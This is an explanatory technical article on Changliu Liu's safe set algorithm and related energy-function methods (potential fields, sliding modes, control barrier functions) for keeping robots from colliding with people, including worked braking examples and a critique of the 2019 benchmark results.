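# Changliu Liu's Safe Set Algorithm and Energy-Function Methods for Safe Robot Control

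## The problem of safe robot motion and the methods before 2014

The safe set algorithm is a method for keeping a robot from colliding with the people and objects around it. At every moment, a computer calculates a single number that measures how dangerous the situation is. While the number is low, the robot carries out its task as usual. Once the number reaches a limit, the algorithm changes the robot's command as little as possible to bring the number back down. Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published the algorithm in 2014. Other engineers have built methods on the same idea, and their names for the number include "potential function" and "barrier function". Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, use "energy function" for all of them.

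Liu was Tomizuka's doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, when the algorithm appeared. She now heads the Intelligent Control Lab at Carnegie Mellon University.

### Safety without standing still

Liu's dissertation, *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions* (2017), addresses how a robot that shares space with people can finish its job reasonably fast without hitting anyone. Its main cases are uncaged factory arms working beside people and automated cars driving among human drivers.

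Slowing the robot down whenever somebody comes near is the obvious solution, but Liu objects that it reduces productivity. This objection is serious on a production line where somebody is near for most of the shift, because manufacturers let the robot out of its cage to combine its productivity with the flexibility of human workers.

Engineers can also make collisions less harmful through the robot's hardware or low-level control. Liu calls this intrinsic safety, and contrasts it with interactive safety, which means avoiding the collision. Intrinsic safety is a poor substitute for interactive safety, because padding that helps a worker bumped by a slow arm does very little for a pedestrian hit by a car. As late as 2022, *Safe Interactive Industrial Robots using Jerk-based Safe Set Algorithm* (Liu, Chen and Liu) reported that existing industrial robots for work with people guaranteed only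 a softer impact. The paper attributed this to the control software, which could not change a trajectory in real time and had no algorithm that guaranteed avoidance within the limits of the robot's dynamics.

Avoiding collisions is harder when the robot and the person each have their own goal. In one of Liu's examples, a guided vehicle's path crosses a worker's on a factory floor. Neither benefits from a collision, but each would get through fastest if the other gave way. Liu makes the robot responsible for avoiding the collision, because a reliable design cannot count on the person to step aside.

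### States, commands and sets that hold

An exact statement of the problem takes a few definitions. The state, written x, is the list of numbers that describes the situation at one instant. For a robot arm these are the angles and speeds of its joints, and for the whole scene they include the position and velocity of the person. The control input, u, is what the computer sends to the robot, for instance a torque or an acceleration for each joint. The usual model that connects the two is control-affine:

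ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here ẋ is the rate at which the state changes. The term f(x) is the part of that change that happens without any command, and g(x) gives the direction and strength with which each part of the command changes the state. For example, a cart on a rail has the state (p, v), where p is its position and v its velocity, and its command u is an acceleration. Its position changes at the rate v whatever the command is, and its velocity changes at the rate u, so f is (v, 0) and g is (0, 1).

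"Affine" means that the command enters only through multiplication by g. The functions f and g can be as complicated as the robot's mechanics require, but at any given state, doubling u doubles its effect. This has a very convenient consequence. If φ is any smooth function of the state, its rate of change is

φ̇ = ∇φ·f(x) + ∇φ·g(x)u

where ∇φ, the gradient, lists how fast φ changes with each component of x. At a given state everything in this expression except u is a known number. A limit on φ̇ therefore splits the possible commands along a flat boundary, with the acceptable ones all on one side, and the nearest acceptable command is then a matter of one short formula.

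The reference control, u0, is the command the robot would carry out for its task if it ignored safety. In Liu's design, it comes from a slower planner that looks further ahead. The safe set is the set of states that count as safe, for example all states where the distance d between robot and person is at least a minimum d_min.

A system can be in the safe set now and still be unable to stay there. A car one metre from a wall at motorway speed, for example, has not crashed but cannot stop in time. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) defines safety as forward invariance of the safe set, which means that a system that starts anywhere inside the set stays inside for as long as the motion continues.

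Forward invariance can be checked without simulating every possible motion, using a condition that the mathematician Mitio Nagumo found in the 1940s and others rediscovered independently around 1970. If the set consists of all states with φ(x) ≤ 0, and its boundary is where φ = 0, then it is forward invariant exactly when φ̇ ≤ 0 at every point of the boundary. This means that motion at the boundary must not point out of the set. The condition only has to hold there because a continuous motion cannot leave the set without passing through the boundary. Ames and colleagues write the condition with the opposite sign, since their function is positive when the state is safe.

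The theorem requires that the gradient of φ not vanish on the boundary. Suppose the safe set x ≤ 0 on a line is described by φ = x³. The gradient is zero at x = 0, so φ̇ is zero there even for a point that is moving out of the set, and the test passes when it should fail. Describing the set with φ = x avoids this problem.

Nagumo's theorem concerns systems with no control input. For a robot, the designer chooses the command u, so the condition becomes that at each point of the boundary, some available command makes φ̇ ≤ 0.

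### Why distance is a poor warning

The natural choice is φ = d_min − d, which is negative while the person is farther away than the minimum distance and zero at that distance. This works for a robot that takes velocity commands, because the computer can set the velocity to zero immediately. Many robots take accelerations instead, including the simulated arm on which Liu tried the algorithm, whose inputs are joint accelerations.

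The rate of change of the distance d is a velocity, which is part of the state. The command u changes the velocity directly, but changes the distance only through the velocity. The factor in front of u in the expression for φ̇ above is therefore zero, and u first appears in the second derivative of d. Control engineers say that distance has relative degree two with respect to the command.

A robot that cannot change its velocity instantly cannot always satisfy Nagumo's condition. For example, a robot may be exactly d_min from a fixed obstacle and closing at 1 metre per second. The condition requires that the distance not be shrinking at that instant, but no command can achieve that, however strong the brakes. With brakes that deliver 2 metres per second squared, the robot takes half a second to stop and ends up a quarter of a metre inside the zone it was supposed to stay out of. No controller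 can therefore make the set of states with d ≥ d_min forward invariant for such a robot, because from some states in the set it cannot avoid leaving.

A usable measure of danger must include closing speed as well as distance, so that it rises early enough for the robot to react. The safety index, the energy function of the safe set algorithm, includes both. The older methods also accounted for speed, in different ways.

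### Potential fields

In the early 1980s engineers mostly left collision avoidance to planning software, which computed a collision-free path for the motors to follow. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, objected that the planning cycle was generally several orders of magnitude slower than the robot's response. He instead put avoidance into the lowest level of control, using an imaginary field of forces in which the goal attracts the arm and obstacles repel it. The motors apply the sum of these forces.

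The repulsion comes from a potential that grows without limit towards the surface of the obstacle and is zero beyond a chosen distance. Khatib set that distance according to the arm's operating speed and its ability to decelerate. The repulsive forces from several obstacles add together. To protect the whole arm and not only its tip, he applied the force at the point of each link closest to the obstacle.

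The method reduces to formulas that a computer can evaluate directly. Khatib ran them on two PDP-11 minicomputers at a servo rate of 225 cycles per second, and demonstrated a PUMA 560 arm avoiding moving obstacles that it tracked by camera. This was impressive for 1986 and helps explain why the method caught on.

Khatib's paper also describes the best-known weakness of the potential field method. In a cluttered space, the attraction to the goal and the repulsion from obstacles can cancel out before the robot reaches the goal, and the robot then stops there. Khatib called these points local minima. He thought that local methods could get a robot out of some of them but would still be limited for complex tasks, and he left the choice of intermediate goals to a higher-level planner.

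Liu's objections are different. She writes that potential fields do not emphasize efficiency and sometimes fail to enforce hard constraints. The first problem arises because the force depends on where the arm is, not on whether its current command is dangerous. An arm that is passing an obstacle sideways, or already backing away from it, therefore receives the same push as one heading straight at it.

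The second objection needs some qualification, because the potential in Khatib's equations is infinite at the obstacle's surface, so an ideal arm could never reach a stationary obstacle. Real motors, though, have a maximum force. More importantly, the sum of forces doesn't include a rule such as "never closer than 30 centimetres". Whether the repulsive force at 30 centimetres is enough to keep the arm from coming closer depends on the arm's speed, the pull of the goal and the gains the engineer chose, and the controller doesn't check whether it is enough.

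### Sliding modes

Sliding mode control grew out of Soviet research in the 1950s on controllers that switch abruptly from one law to another. The designer chooses a surface in the space of states, and the controller pushes the state hard towards it from either side. Once the state reaches the surface, rapid switching keeps it there as it slides along.

*A Reactive Sliding-Mode Algorithm for Collision Avoidance in Robotic Systems* (Gracia, Garelli and Sala, 2013), the version that Liu cites, uses one-sided sliding-mode control, with the edge of the allowed region as the surface. Inside the region, the controller does nothing and the robot follows its reference. When the state reaches the edge and is about to leave, the controller applies an inward push strong enough to overcome whatever is driving the robot outwards. The push stops once the state is back inside, the state drifts out again,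 and in theory this cycle repeats infinitely fast. The switching averages out to exactly the correction that keeps the state on the edge, so nobody has to calculate that correction or know accurately what is driving the robot outwards. The method needs only a little linear algebra.

They also accounted for speed. They replaced the original constraint function σ, which is positive when the robot violates the constraint, with σ + Kσ̇, where K is a positive constant. With σ = d_min − d, the new constraint limits the closing speed to (d − d_min)/K, which falls to zero as d reaches d_min. If K is half a second, a robot with a metre to spare may approach at 2 metres per second, and one with 20 centimetres to spare at 0.4. Since σ̇ contains the velocity, the acceleration command now immediately affects the rate of change of the constraint, as Nagumo's condition requires.

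Gracia and colleagues describe their method as a limit case of potential fields. In effect, the field is zero throughout the allowed region and rises abruptly at its edge, so unlike an ordinary potential field, it doesn't push the robot unnecessarily.

Liu makes the same two complaints about sliding modes as about potential fields, but they seem somewhat harsh here. Gracia and colleagues proved that their allowed region is forward invariant, given bounded disturbances and a large enough push. The proof also requires the active constraints to be independent. The method may break down in ordinary situations, such as a robot between two people, where two obstacles require pushes in opposite directions.

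There is little to criticise about efficiency with one constraint and infinitely fast switching, because the average push is no larger than necessary. Real controllers, however, switch at a finite rate, so the state chatters back and forth across the constraint boundary. Gracia and colleagues smoothed the push with a filter and recommended a security margin to cover the chatter, sensor noise and tracking errors, but the robot may not use the space within that margin. With several constraints at once, their controller adds up the separate pushes, and the sum is generally not the smallest correction that would work. They mention solving a small optimization problem for the correction instead, but say they preferred something simpler.

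### Planning the whole motion

The direct way to make the motion efficient is to write the entire task as one optimization problem and find the lowest-cost motion that satisfies the robot's dynamics and input limits and stays within the safe set. Researchers had done this before 2014, with safety as a hard constraint, but the problem is slow to solve.

Planning safe robot motion is difficult because the free space around an obstacle is not convex. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, and optimization over convex sets is fast and dependable. If a person is standing in the middle of a room, a robot can pass on the left or the right, but the average of those two paths goes through the person. A solver that improves a path by small steps cannot move it from one side to the other, so it may settle on the worse one. The robot's nonlinear dynamics make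 the problem harder.

The standard workaround, sequential quadratic programming, replaces the hard problem with a series of easier approximations and solves each in turn. It had worked well for planning done in advance, but it is a general-purpose method that doesn't use the structure of motion planning, and Liu judges that it usually misses the real-time deadline. In an emergency, that deadline is short. Her simulated arm picked a new command every tenth of a second, and a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 20 centimetres in that time.

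Long plans are also difficult because people are hard to predict, and a faster computer would not change that. Uncertainty about where a person will be grows with every step into the future. A plan that must be safe wherever the person might go has to avoid more and more of the room, so the robot ends up about as cautious as the one that slows down whenever somebody is near.

Liu therefore ran two planners in parallel. A slower planner looks far ahead and supplies the reference control, which a second planner, looking only a moment ahead, corrects when safety requires it. This is close to the division of labour Khatib had recommended, and the reason is similar. A controller that looks only a short way ahead can get stuck, and Liu concedes that in general it is very hard to guarantee that such a controller ever reaches the goal.

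The fast planner still had to find the command closest to u0 that keeps the state in the safe set, and shortening the planning horizon does not make that set convex. Liu and Tomizuka constrained the rate of change of a safety index instead of constraining the state directly, because in a control-affine model this constraint is linear in the command.

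## The safe set algorithm at Berkeley, 2014 to 2018

A limit on φ̇ protects people only if φ measures danger well, and distance alone does not for a robot that takes acceleration commands. Liu and Tomizuka therefore needed a general way to build φ from the designer's definition of "safe".

### Building the safety index

Liu's dissertation, which restates the 2014 paper, sets three conditions on a safety index:

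1. φ has a rate of change φ̇ everywhere.
2. The command always affects φ̇, so ∂φ̇/∂u is never zero.
3. If the robot starts in the safe set, and its commands make φ fall whenever φ is zero or more, it never reaches an unsafe state.

She gives a construction for any safe set that a smooth function φ0 describes, with φ0 ≤ 0 in the safe states. The designer differentiates φ0 with respect to time until the command appears. If this takes n differentiations, the index is

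φ = φ0 + k₁φ̇0 + … + kₙ₋₁φ0⁽ⁿ⁻¹⁾

where the last term contains the (n−1)th derivative of φ0. The coefficients must make every root of 1 + k₁s + … + kₙ₋₁sⁿ⁻¹ = 0 a negative real number.

For a robot controlled by acceleration commands, n is 2 and the only root is −1/k₁, so any positive k₁ works. With φ0 = d_min − d, the construction gives φ = d_min − d − k₁ḋ. Gracia and colleagues used the same expression in their sliding mode controller, and it limits the closing speed in the same way.

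The condition on the roots matters when n is 3 or more, for example when the command sets the rate of change of acceleration. If the roots are real and negative, the polynomial splits into factors (1 + as)(1 + bs) with a and b positive. Keeping φ ≤ 0 then keeps φ0 + bφ̇0 at or below zero, which keeps φ0 at or below zero, provided both start there. Complex roots don't allow this split, so φ0 could rise above zero while φ stayed at zero, like a weight on a poorly damped spring swinging past its resting point.

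For her arms and vehicles, Liu used a variant with the squared distance:

φ = D − d² − kḋ

Here k is positive and D is slightly larger than d_min². The extra amount covers the time between commands, when the computer cannot react. In the simplified case where D equals d_min², the first two terms cancel at the minimum distance and leave φ = −kḋ. If φ ≤ 0, then ḋ ≥ 0, so the gap cannot shrink. At larger distances, φ ≤ 0 allows a closing speed of up to (d² − D)/k. This limit grows with the square of the distance, so the index hardly restricts a robot that is far from anybody.

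The set of states where φ and φ0 are both zero or less is invariant. If the system starts in this set, φ can become positive only by rising through zero, but at zero the algorithm makes it fall at a rate of at least η. So φ stays at or below zero, and by construction φ0 does too. If φ is positive at the start, perhaps because somebody has just stepped out from behind a machine, it returns to zero within φ/η seconds.

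Liu's third condition is slightly stronger than this, because it covers a start anywhere in the safe set, even at d_min with the gap still closing, when it is too late to brake. *Safe and Efficient Exploration of Human Models During Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) states the guarantee more carefully. There the invariant set is only the part of the safe set where φ ≤ 0 and φ0 ≤ 0 both hold.

### From a set of states to a half-space of commands

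Write x_R for the robot's part of the state and x_H for the people's part, and let f and g describe the robot's own dynamics. Then

φ̇ = (∂φ/∂x_R)g·u + (∂φ/∂x_R)f + (∂φ/∂x_H)ẋ_H

When φ is zero or more, the algorithm requires φ̇ ≤ −η. Moving everything except the command to the right-hand side gives

L·u ≤ S, with L = (∂φ/∂x_R)g and S = −η − (∂φ/∂x_H)ẋ_H − (∂φ/∂x_R)f

The three parts of S are the safety margin and two terms that compensate for the motion of the people and the robot's inertia. If a person walks towards the robot, S falls and fewer commands are acceptable. When φ is negative, Liu sets S to infinity, so every command is acceptable. A control barrier function would limit φ̇ in those states too.

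Like any limit on φ̇, the constraint L·u ≤ S restricts commands to one side of a flat boundary. This half-space is convex even though the set of safe positions around a person is not. This works because the constraint only limits what the robot does next and does not determine whether it should eventually pass the person on the left or the right.

The algorithm then solves a quadratic program, meaning an optimization with a quadratic cost and linear constraints:

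minimize (u − u0)ᵀQ(u − u0) subject to L·u ≤ S

The matrix Q sets the penalty for changing each part of the command. Liu recommends matching it to the curvature of the task's cost function, so that the correction disturbs the task as little as possible. In one simulation of an arm, she used the inertia matrix, which penalizes extra torque on the heavier link more.

If the motors can deliver any command, the program has a closed-form solution:

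u* = u0 − c·Q⁻¹Lᵀ/(LQ⁻¹Lᵀ), where c is the larger of L·u0 − S and zero

The number c measures how much u0 violates the constraint. If u0 satisfies the constraint, c is zero and the robot carries out u0 unchanged. Otherwise, the formula moves the command just far enough to reach the boundary. When Q is the identity matrix, this is an ordinary perpendicular projection.

The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out every command the formula produces, which real motors and brakes cannot always do. The engineer must also know f and g, and must include in S a bound on the error in predicting people's motion.

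L must also not be zero, because the command has no effect on φ̇ when it is. For an arm, L is zero when the arm is stretched out straight and points directly at a person, because accelerating its joints then moves the tip sideways, not backwards. Liu and Tomizuka (2018), in *Robot Safe Interaction System for Intelligent Industrial Co-Robots*, excluded such poses and assumed that the person's hand stays away from the base of the robot. Liu's formula for a vehicle also gives L = 0 when the vehicle is standing still with a person exactly beside it, since neither accelerating nor steering can immediately move it sideways.

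### A braking example

Suppose a robot is approaching a fixed obstacle at v = 2 metres per second. The minimum distance is 1 metre, k is 2, η is 0.5 and D is 1. Since ḋ = −v, the safety index is φ = 1 − d² + 2v.

At 3 metres, φ = 1 − 9 + 4 = −4, and the robot carries on with its task. At 2 metres, φ = 1 − 4 + 4 = 1, and the algorithm has to act. If the robot brakes at a rate a, the index changes at the rate φ̇ = 2dv − ka. Requiring φ̇ ≤ −η gives

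a ≥ (2dv + η)/k = (8 + 0.5)/2 = 4.25 metres per second squared

The obstacle is not moving, so the term for people's motion is zero. The margin adds 0.5 to the numerator and the robot's motion adds 8. If u0 is the command to continue at constant speed, the projection formula gives exactly this braking.

A robot that had tracked the obstacle from the start would have acted earlier, when the index reached zero at about 2.24 metres. At that distance the same formula gives 4.7 metres per second squared. From there an ideal controller slows the robot as it approaches and keeps it from crossing the 1-metre line.

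In the case at 2 metres with φ = 1, the robot detected the obstacle late. If it then makes φ fall at exactly 0.5 per second, φ takes two seconds to return to zero, and the robot gets as close as about 96 centimetres before the gap starts to widen. This small violation shows why the guarantee covers only robots that start with φ ≤ 0. A larger η would return φ to zero sooner but require harder braking.

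### Uncertainty about people

When an obstacle moves, S depends on a prediction of its motion, which may be wrong. The safe set algorithm subtracts a constant λ from S to cover the error. Choosing λ is difficult because the robot's predictions are poor when it starts observing a person and improve over time. A constant large enough for the first few seconds is therefore too cautious afterwards.

*Safe Exploration* (2015), also by Liu and Tomizuka, replaces the constant with a bound that the robot updates as it learns. The robot fits a simple model of the person's motion and keeps adjusting it. Alongside the prediction of the person's next state, it estimates a covariance matrix X, which describes how large the prediction error is likely to be in each direction. The new bound is

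λ = (3/t_s)·√((∂φ/∂x_H)X(∂φ/∂x_H)ᵀ) + λ0

where t_s is the time between predictions and λ0 covers other errors. The square root is one standard deviation of the error's effect on φ. Multiplying by three covers 99.7 per cent of cases if the error follows a Gaussian distribution, and dividing by t_s turns the error into a rate. With several people, the robot adds up one such term for each. The authors call this the safe exploration algorithm.

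Liu treats the remaining 0.3 per cent as negligible, but at ten predictions a second it amounts to roughly a hundred errors an hour outside the bound, about half of them in the harmless direction. A single error means only that φ may fall more slowly than intended, or rise, for a tenth of a second, which is far from a collision. A larger worry is that the estimated covariance may be wrong. In a test on a simple one-dimensional system, the three-sigma bound contained every measured error over 1,000 steps. However, Liu set some of the learning parameters by hand, and she warns that the learning could become unstable with complicated dynamics.

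She compared the two algorithms on a simulated vehicle that had to cross a floor while staying at least 3 units away from a person walking across its route. A human subject steered the simulated person in real time with a trackpad. Under the safe set algorithm, the vehicle accelerated immediately and then slowed as the person came near, and the graph of its speed is jagged. Under the safe exploration algorithm, the vehicle waited about 50 time steps until its predictions had improved, kept a larger distance for roughly the first 150 steps, and changed speed much more smoothly. The distance stayed above 3 units in both cases.

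Liu sums up the two behaviours as "move and modify" and "move only if confident". The comparison illustrates this difference well, but it is weak evidence about which algorithm is better in general, because it shows one run of each and a person steering live is unlikely to repeat the same path exactly. Both algorithms switch on at φ = 0, so the switch alone cannot explain the serrated speed.

The extra calculation takes a lot of computing time in a crowd, so Liu gave each person a separate index and used the safe exploration algorithm only for newcomers. Once the error estimate for a person settles, the robot returns to a constant λ for that person. In a simulation with several human-controlled figures, one figure appeared from behind another, and the large uncertainty about it made the robot move away abruptly, with a spike in speed. The robot still kept the minimum distance from everybody.

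### Why a slower planner runs alongside

The safety constraint removes dangerous commands but does not find a path around obstacles. If a person stands directly between a robot and its goal, and u0 always points straight at the goal, the correction cancels the robot's motion towards the person but adds no sideways motion. The robot therefore stops in front of the person and waits. This resembles the local minima that Khatib described for potential fields.

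The slower planner avoids many of these dead ends because the u0 it supplies already goes around the person. It uses only a rough prediction of where people will be and leaves the uncertainty to the safety controller. But if the planner's route passes too close to somebody, the safety controller will keep overriding it. Liu and Tomizuka therefore gave the planner an extra safety margin, so that the safety controller doesn't need to intervene as long as the predictions are correct. They left a proof of the combined system's stability for future work.

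The first version of the industrial system planned its long-term motion offline without accounting for people, so the arm could get trapped. The 2018 version's planner accounts for moving obstacles with Liu's convex feasible set algorithm, which repeatedly selects a convex region of the free space around the current path and finds the best path within it. On the real robot's planning task, this took 0.341 seconds on average, compared with 3.726 seconds for sequential quadratic programming and 2.384 seconds for another standard solver. Even 0.341 seconds is much too slow for an emergency response, which is a good reason to keep the safety controller separate.

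### Tests on simulated arms

Liu first tried the safe set algorithm on a simulated two-link arm that shared a flat workspace with a circle representing a person. In one scenario, the person rushed towards the arm when both were close to their goals, and the arm backed away. In another, the person suddenly moved away from all the goals in the robot's prediction model. The arm retreated again, even though the robot had wrongly predicted where the person was going. The second scenario is more informative because a safety controller is most useful when prediction fails.

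In a later simulation, a six-joint Fanuc M16iB arm had to follow a path while staying at least 20 centimetres from a person. To calculate distances quickly, Liu enclosed each rigid part of the robot and the person in a capsule, a cylinder with rounded ends. The arm followed its path perfectly while the person was far away, left it when the person came near, and kept the required distance throughout. In the simulation, the arm's motors followed every command perfectly, and the person could move across the floor but not reach or bend.

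The safety controller took 9.5 milliseconds per step on a laptop. Finding the closest points between the robot's six capsules and the person's ten took 8.8 of those milliseconds, so the optimization itself took little time. Modelling only three of the robot's joints cut the total to 5.5 milliseconds. Also replacing the person's capsules with spheres cut it to 0.77 milliseconds, but spheres fit a human body badly and may make the robot too cautious.

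Liu and Tomizuka found the same pattern in 2018, when a depth camera fed a real person's movements into a simulation of a six-joint arm. Solving the quadratic program took 0.4 milliseconds, and setting up the constraint took 3.9. The safety controller began moving the arm away from the person at step 22 and kept it at a distance. Without the controller, the person would have been within 20 centimetres of the arm from step 30 to step 110.

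### Tests on real arms

For the hardware test, Liu and Tomizuka used a FANUC LR Mate 200iD/7L, a six-joint industrial arm. The arm had to pick up a workpiece and place it in a box while people at a safe distance moved an obstacle around the arm. The safety controller, now compiled in C, took less than a millisecond per step. The arm usually followed the planner's route, but the safety controller changed its motion when the obstacle did not move as predicted. The paper shows these detours in photographs but does not report how close the obstacle came, so the test is better evidence of the method's speed and practicality than of the size of its safety margin.

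In *SERoCS*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018) put a person next to the same model of arm. The safety controller ran 1,000 times a second, but the camera delivered about ten pictures a second. Between pictures, the robot assumed that the person kept moving at the same speed. In the first experiment, the arm was idle while the person worked at a table. When the person reached across for a part without noticing the arm, the arm moved up out of the way. It did this four times, and the distance between the arm and the person always stayed above 20 centimetres.

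The camera tracked markers on the person's helmet, so that distance applies only to the head. The result does not show that the arm would have avoided a hand.

In the second experiment, the robot fetched a motherboard and brought it to the person, who was working inside a computer case. The long-term planner, which ran five times a second, chose a route around the person's right side. The person kept moving, so the safety controller had to push the arm away once before the robot could finish. The camera sometimes lost sight of the person when other objects blocked its view. Liu and colleagues report that the system can compensate for gaps of less than a second, but warn that a longer loss could put the person in great danger.

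Liu and Tomizuka also acknowledge that the method cannot prevent every collision on a factory floor, because an arm with a fixed base cannot move out of reach of someone determined to hit it. They recommend combining the algorithm with hardware that softens impacts, and suggest running it on two independent channels in case one fails.

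## The 2019 framework and its links to barrier functions and potential fields

The safe set algorithm does not change the reference control until φ reaches zero. In the year it appeared, Aaron Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada introduced control barrier functions in a paper on adaptive cruise control. These functions limit how fast φ can rise in every state. Because the two methods are so similar, Wei and Liu set out in 2019 to write them in one form, together with potential fields and sliding modes, and to test which works best.

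### Control barrier functions

The word "barrier" comes from optimization, where a barrier function added to the cost keeps the search out of unwanted regions. In the 2000s researchers used barrier certificates to prove that existing systems were safe, and others then adapted the idea to choosing commands. Ames and colleagues explain that the early versions were stricter than necessary because they effectively required φ̇ ≤ 0 throughout the safe set, not only on its boundary. With φ = d_min − d, a robot ten metres from a person could never come closer.

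A control barrier function (CBF) relaxes the limit when the state is safe. Ames and colleagues write it as h, which is positive in safe states, and require that in every state some available command satisfies

ḣ ≥ −κ(h)

where κ is a strictly increasing function with κ(0) = 0. Setting h = −φ and κ(h) = λh, with λ positive, gives φ̇ ≤ −λφ. Deep inside the safe set φ is strongly negative, so it may rise fast. The permitted rate shrinks as φ approaches zero, and at φ = 0 what remains is Nagumo's condition.

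The 2014 version used a function that grows without limit at the boundary, much like Khatib's potential. Ames and his co-authors later moved to h, which is also defined outside the safe set, so it still works after noise pushes the system out. In the cruise control example, h = D − τv, where D is the distance to the car ahead, v is the speed of the following car and τ is the minimum time gap. When the car ahead is stationary, this is the speed limit of Gracia and colleagues with d_min = 0.

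The controller picks the command closest to u0 that satisfies the condition. This is the safe set algorithm's quadratic program with −λφ in place of −η, and without the switch at φ = 0.

### One form for four methods

Write φ̇ = b + L·u, where L = ∇φ·g as before and b = ∇φ·f is the part of φ̇ that the command cannot influence. In their simplest forms, the four methods are:

| Method | When it changes u0 | New command |
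|---|---|---|
| Potential field method (PFM) | φ ≥ 0 | u0 − c₁Lᵀ |
| Sliding mode algorithm (SMA) | φ ≥ 0 | u0 − c₂Lᵀ, with c₂ large enough to make φ̇ negative |
| Safe set algorithm (SSA) | φ ≥ 0 and u0 gives φ̇ > −η | closest command to u0 with φ̇ = −η |
| Control barrier function (CBF) | u0 gives φ̇ > −λφ | closest command to u0 with φ̇ = −λφ |

Wei and Liu split every command into a part parallel to L and a part perpendicular to it. Only the parallel part affects φ̇. For a robot driving straight at an obstacle, braking is the parallel part and accelerating sideways is the perpendicular part, which has no effect on φ̇ at that instant.

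The parallel part has the form αLᵀ, so a single number α describes it. For the reference control this number is μ = L·u0/‖L‖². The largest value that satisfies a limit φ̇ ≤ ξ is γ = (ξ − b)/‖L‖², and u0 breaks the limit when μ exceeds γ. (The extended version of the paper prints this test the wrong way round in one definition, but the proof has it right.) Theorem 1 of the paper states that all four methods leave the perpendicular part of u0 unchanged and differ only in α:

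- PFM uses μ − c₁ when φ ≥ 0.
- SMA uses μ − c₂ when φ ≥ 0.
- SSA uses γ, with ξ = −η, when φ ≥ 0 and μ exceeds γ.
- CBF uses γ, with ξ = −λφ, whenever μ exceeds γ.

In every other case α stays at μ, which means that the robot carries out u0.

PFM and SMA therefore have the same formula, but only SMA puts a condition on the constant. In the braking example, u is the acceleration towards the obstacle. When the robot is 2 metres from the obstacle and moving towards it at 2 metres per second, b is 8 and L is 2. With c₁ = 1, the robot brakes at 2 metres per second squared, and φ still rises at 4 per second. With a constant of 3, it brakes at 6 metres per second squared, although SSA would need only 4.25. SSA and CBF calculate how much to brake from b and L, whereas an engineer using PFM or SMA has to find one constant that works in every situation.

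The result for PFM is looser than those for the other three methods. A potential field pushes on a point in ordinary space, and the controller must translate that push into joint commands, which usually can't be done exactly. Wei and Liu measure the mismatch with a squared error and take one gradient step of unit size from u0, which gives u0 − c₁Lᵀ. A different step size or a second step would give a different command. The derivation also has to describe the point by its velocity as well as its position, because an acceleration has no immediate effect on position.

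Theorem 1 covers only plain least-distance corrections. When Liu weighted the correction with an arm's inertia matrix, the perpendicular part changed too. Wei and Liu think such changes could be useful in arms with more joints than the task needs, where the elbow could dodge a person while the gripper stays on its path, but they left this for later work.

### Braking early or late

Suppose the robot from the braking example reaches each distance below at 2 metres per second, again with λ = 1 and η = 0.5. The table gives the braking each method requires, in metres per second squared. The last column is for the sublevel safe set algorithm (SSS), which Wei and Liu derived from the comparison.

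| Distance | φ | CBF | SSA | SSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 m | −11 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 m | −4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 m | 1 | 4.5 | 4.25 | 4.5 |

The CBF robot starts to slow down at 5 metres, so it would reach shorter distances at a lower speed. The SSA robot keeps its full speed until about 2.24 metres and then has to brake hard.

How early the CBF intervenes depends on λ. With λ = 2, it requires nothing at 4 metres, 2 metres per second squared at 3 metres, and 5 metres per second squared at 2 metres.

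Wei and Liu reasoned that each method wastes effort in its own way. CBF corrects the robot in states that are still safe. SSA waits, but then demands the same rate of decrease whether φ is barely above zero or far above it. SSS takes the switch from SSA and the scaling from CBF:

choose the u closest to u0 such that φ̇ ≤ −λφ, whenever φ ≥ 0

At φ = 0, SSS requires only that φ not increase, so the robot brakes at about 4.5, compared with the 4.7 that SSA requires. The two methods require equal braking when φ is 0.5, and SSS requires harder braking when φ is larger.

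According to the paper, SSS should be more efficient than both SSA and CBF however the engineer sets the parameters. This prediction is sound for CBF with the same λ, at least at any single moment, because SSS allows every command that CBF allows. It does not always hold for SSA, since SSS brakes harder than SSA in the last row of the table.

### The 2019 benchmark

To test the methods over a whole task, Wei and Liu built a simulator in which a robot and a person each pursue a series of goals in a shared space. The four robots were a ball rolling on a plane, a unicycle, a two-joint SCARA arm and a four-joint arm. Wei and Liu trained a model to control the simulated person, using recordings of three people who guided the figure to 100 goals. They tested every controller on the same 40 scenarios, each 30 seconds long, at 20 frames per second and with noisy measurements.

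All the methods used Liu's squared-distance index, with D equal to d_min². The benchmark therefore compares ways of responding to φ, and its PFM differs from Khatib's original, whose force depends only on position.

The efficiency score is the average number of goals the robot reaches. The safety score is meant to penalize rushing towards the person, and more heavily at close range:

safety = −Σ min(0, log(d/d_s))·ḋ

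where d_s is the distance beyond which nothing counts. Taken literally, this formula has a flaw. The robot earns back on the way out what it lost on the way in, so one that darts close to the person and retreats loses almost nothing. The software may count approaches only, but the paper does not describe such a rule.

Wei and Liu ran each method with many settings of d_min, k and the method's own constant, plotted safety against efficiency, and drew a curve around the best points. SSA did well with lax settings, while CBF lagged. With cautious settings, CBF outperformed most of the other methods, because every method then intervenes often and CBF's corrections are mostly small. SSS had the best curve in the vast majority of cases.

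The hybrid score is the highest efficiency a method reached without any collision, and a dash marks a method that collided:

| | Ball | Unicycle | SCARA | Four-joint arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSS | 7.23 | 3.13 | 0.96 | 5.23 |
| CBF | 6.07 | 2.73 | 0.37 | 2.53 |
| SSA | 5.17 | 2.37 | – | 4.53 |
| SMA | 5.37 | 3.23 | 0.39 | 5.83 |
| PFM | 2.50 | – | 0.03 | 4.10 |

SSS beat both of the methods it combines on all four robots, which is decent support for the idea behind it. It came first overall only on the ball and the SCARA arm. SMA came first on the other two, which Wei and Liu had not expected. They do not explain why SSA collided on the SCARA arm. SSA's guarantee assumes continuous correction and a reliable bound on prediction errors, and a simulation with 20 noisy frames per second provides neither.

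On the ball, SMA reached more than twice as many goals as PFM. This is odd because the two have the same formula by Theorem 1, so they should score the same with the same range of constants. Either Wei and Liu tried different constants for the two, or their software translates the potential field's push differently from their proof. Either explanation makes the gaps between other methods harder to trust, especially small ones such as 3.23 against 3.13.

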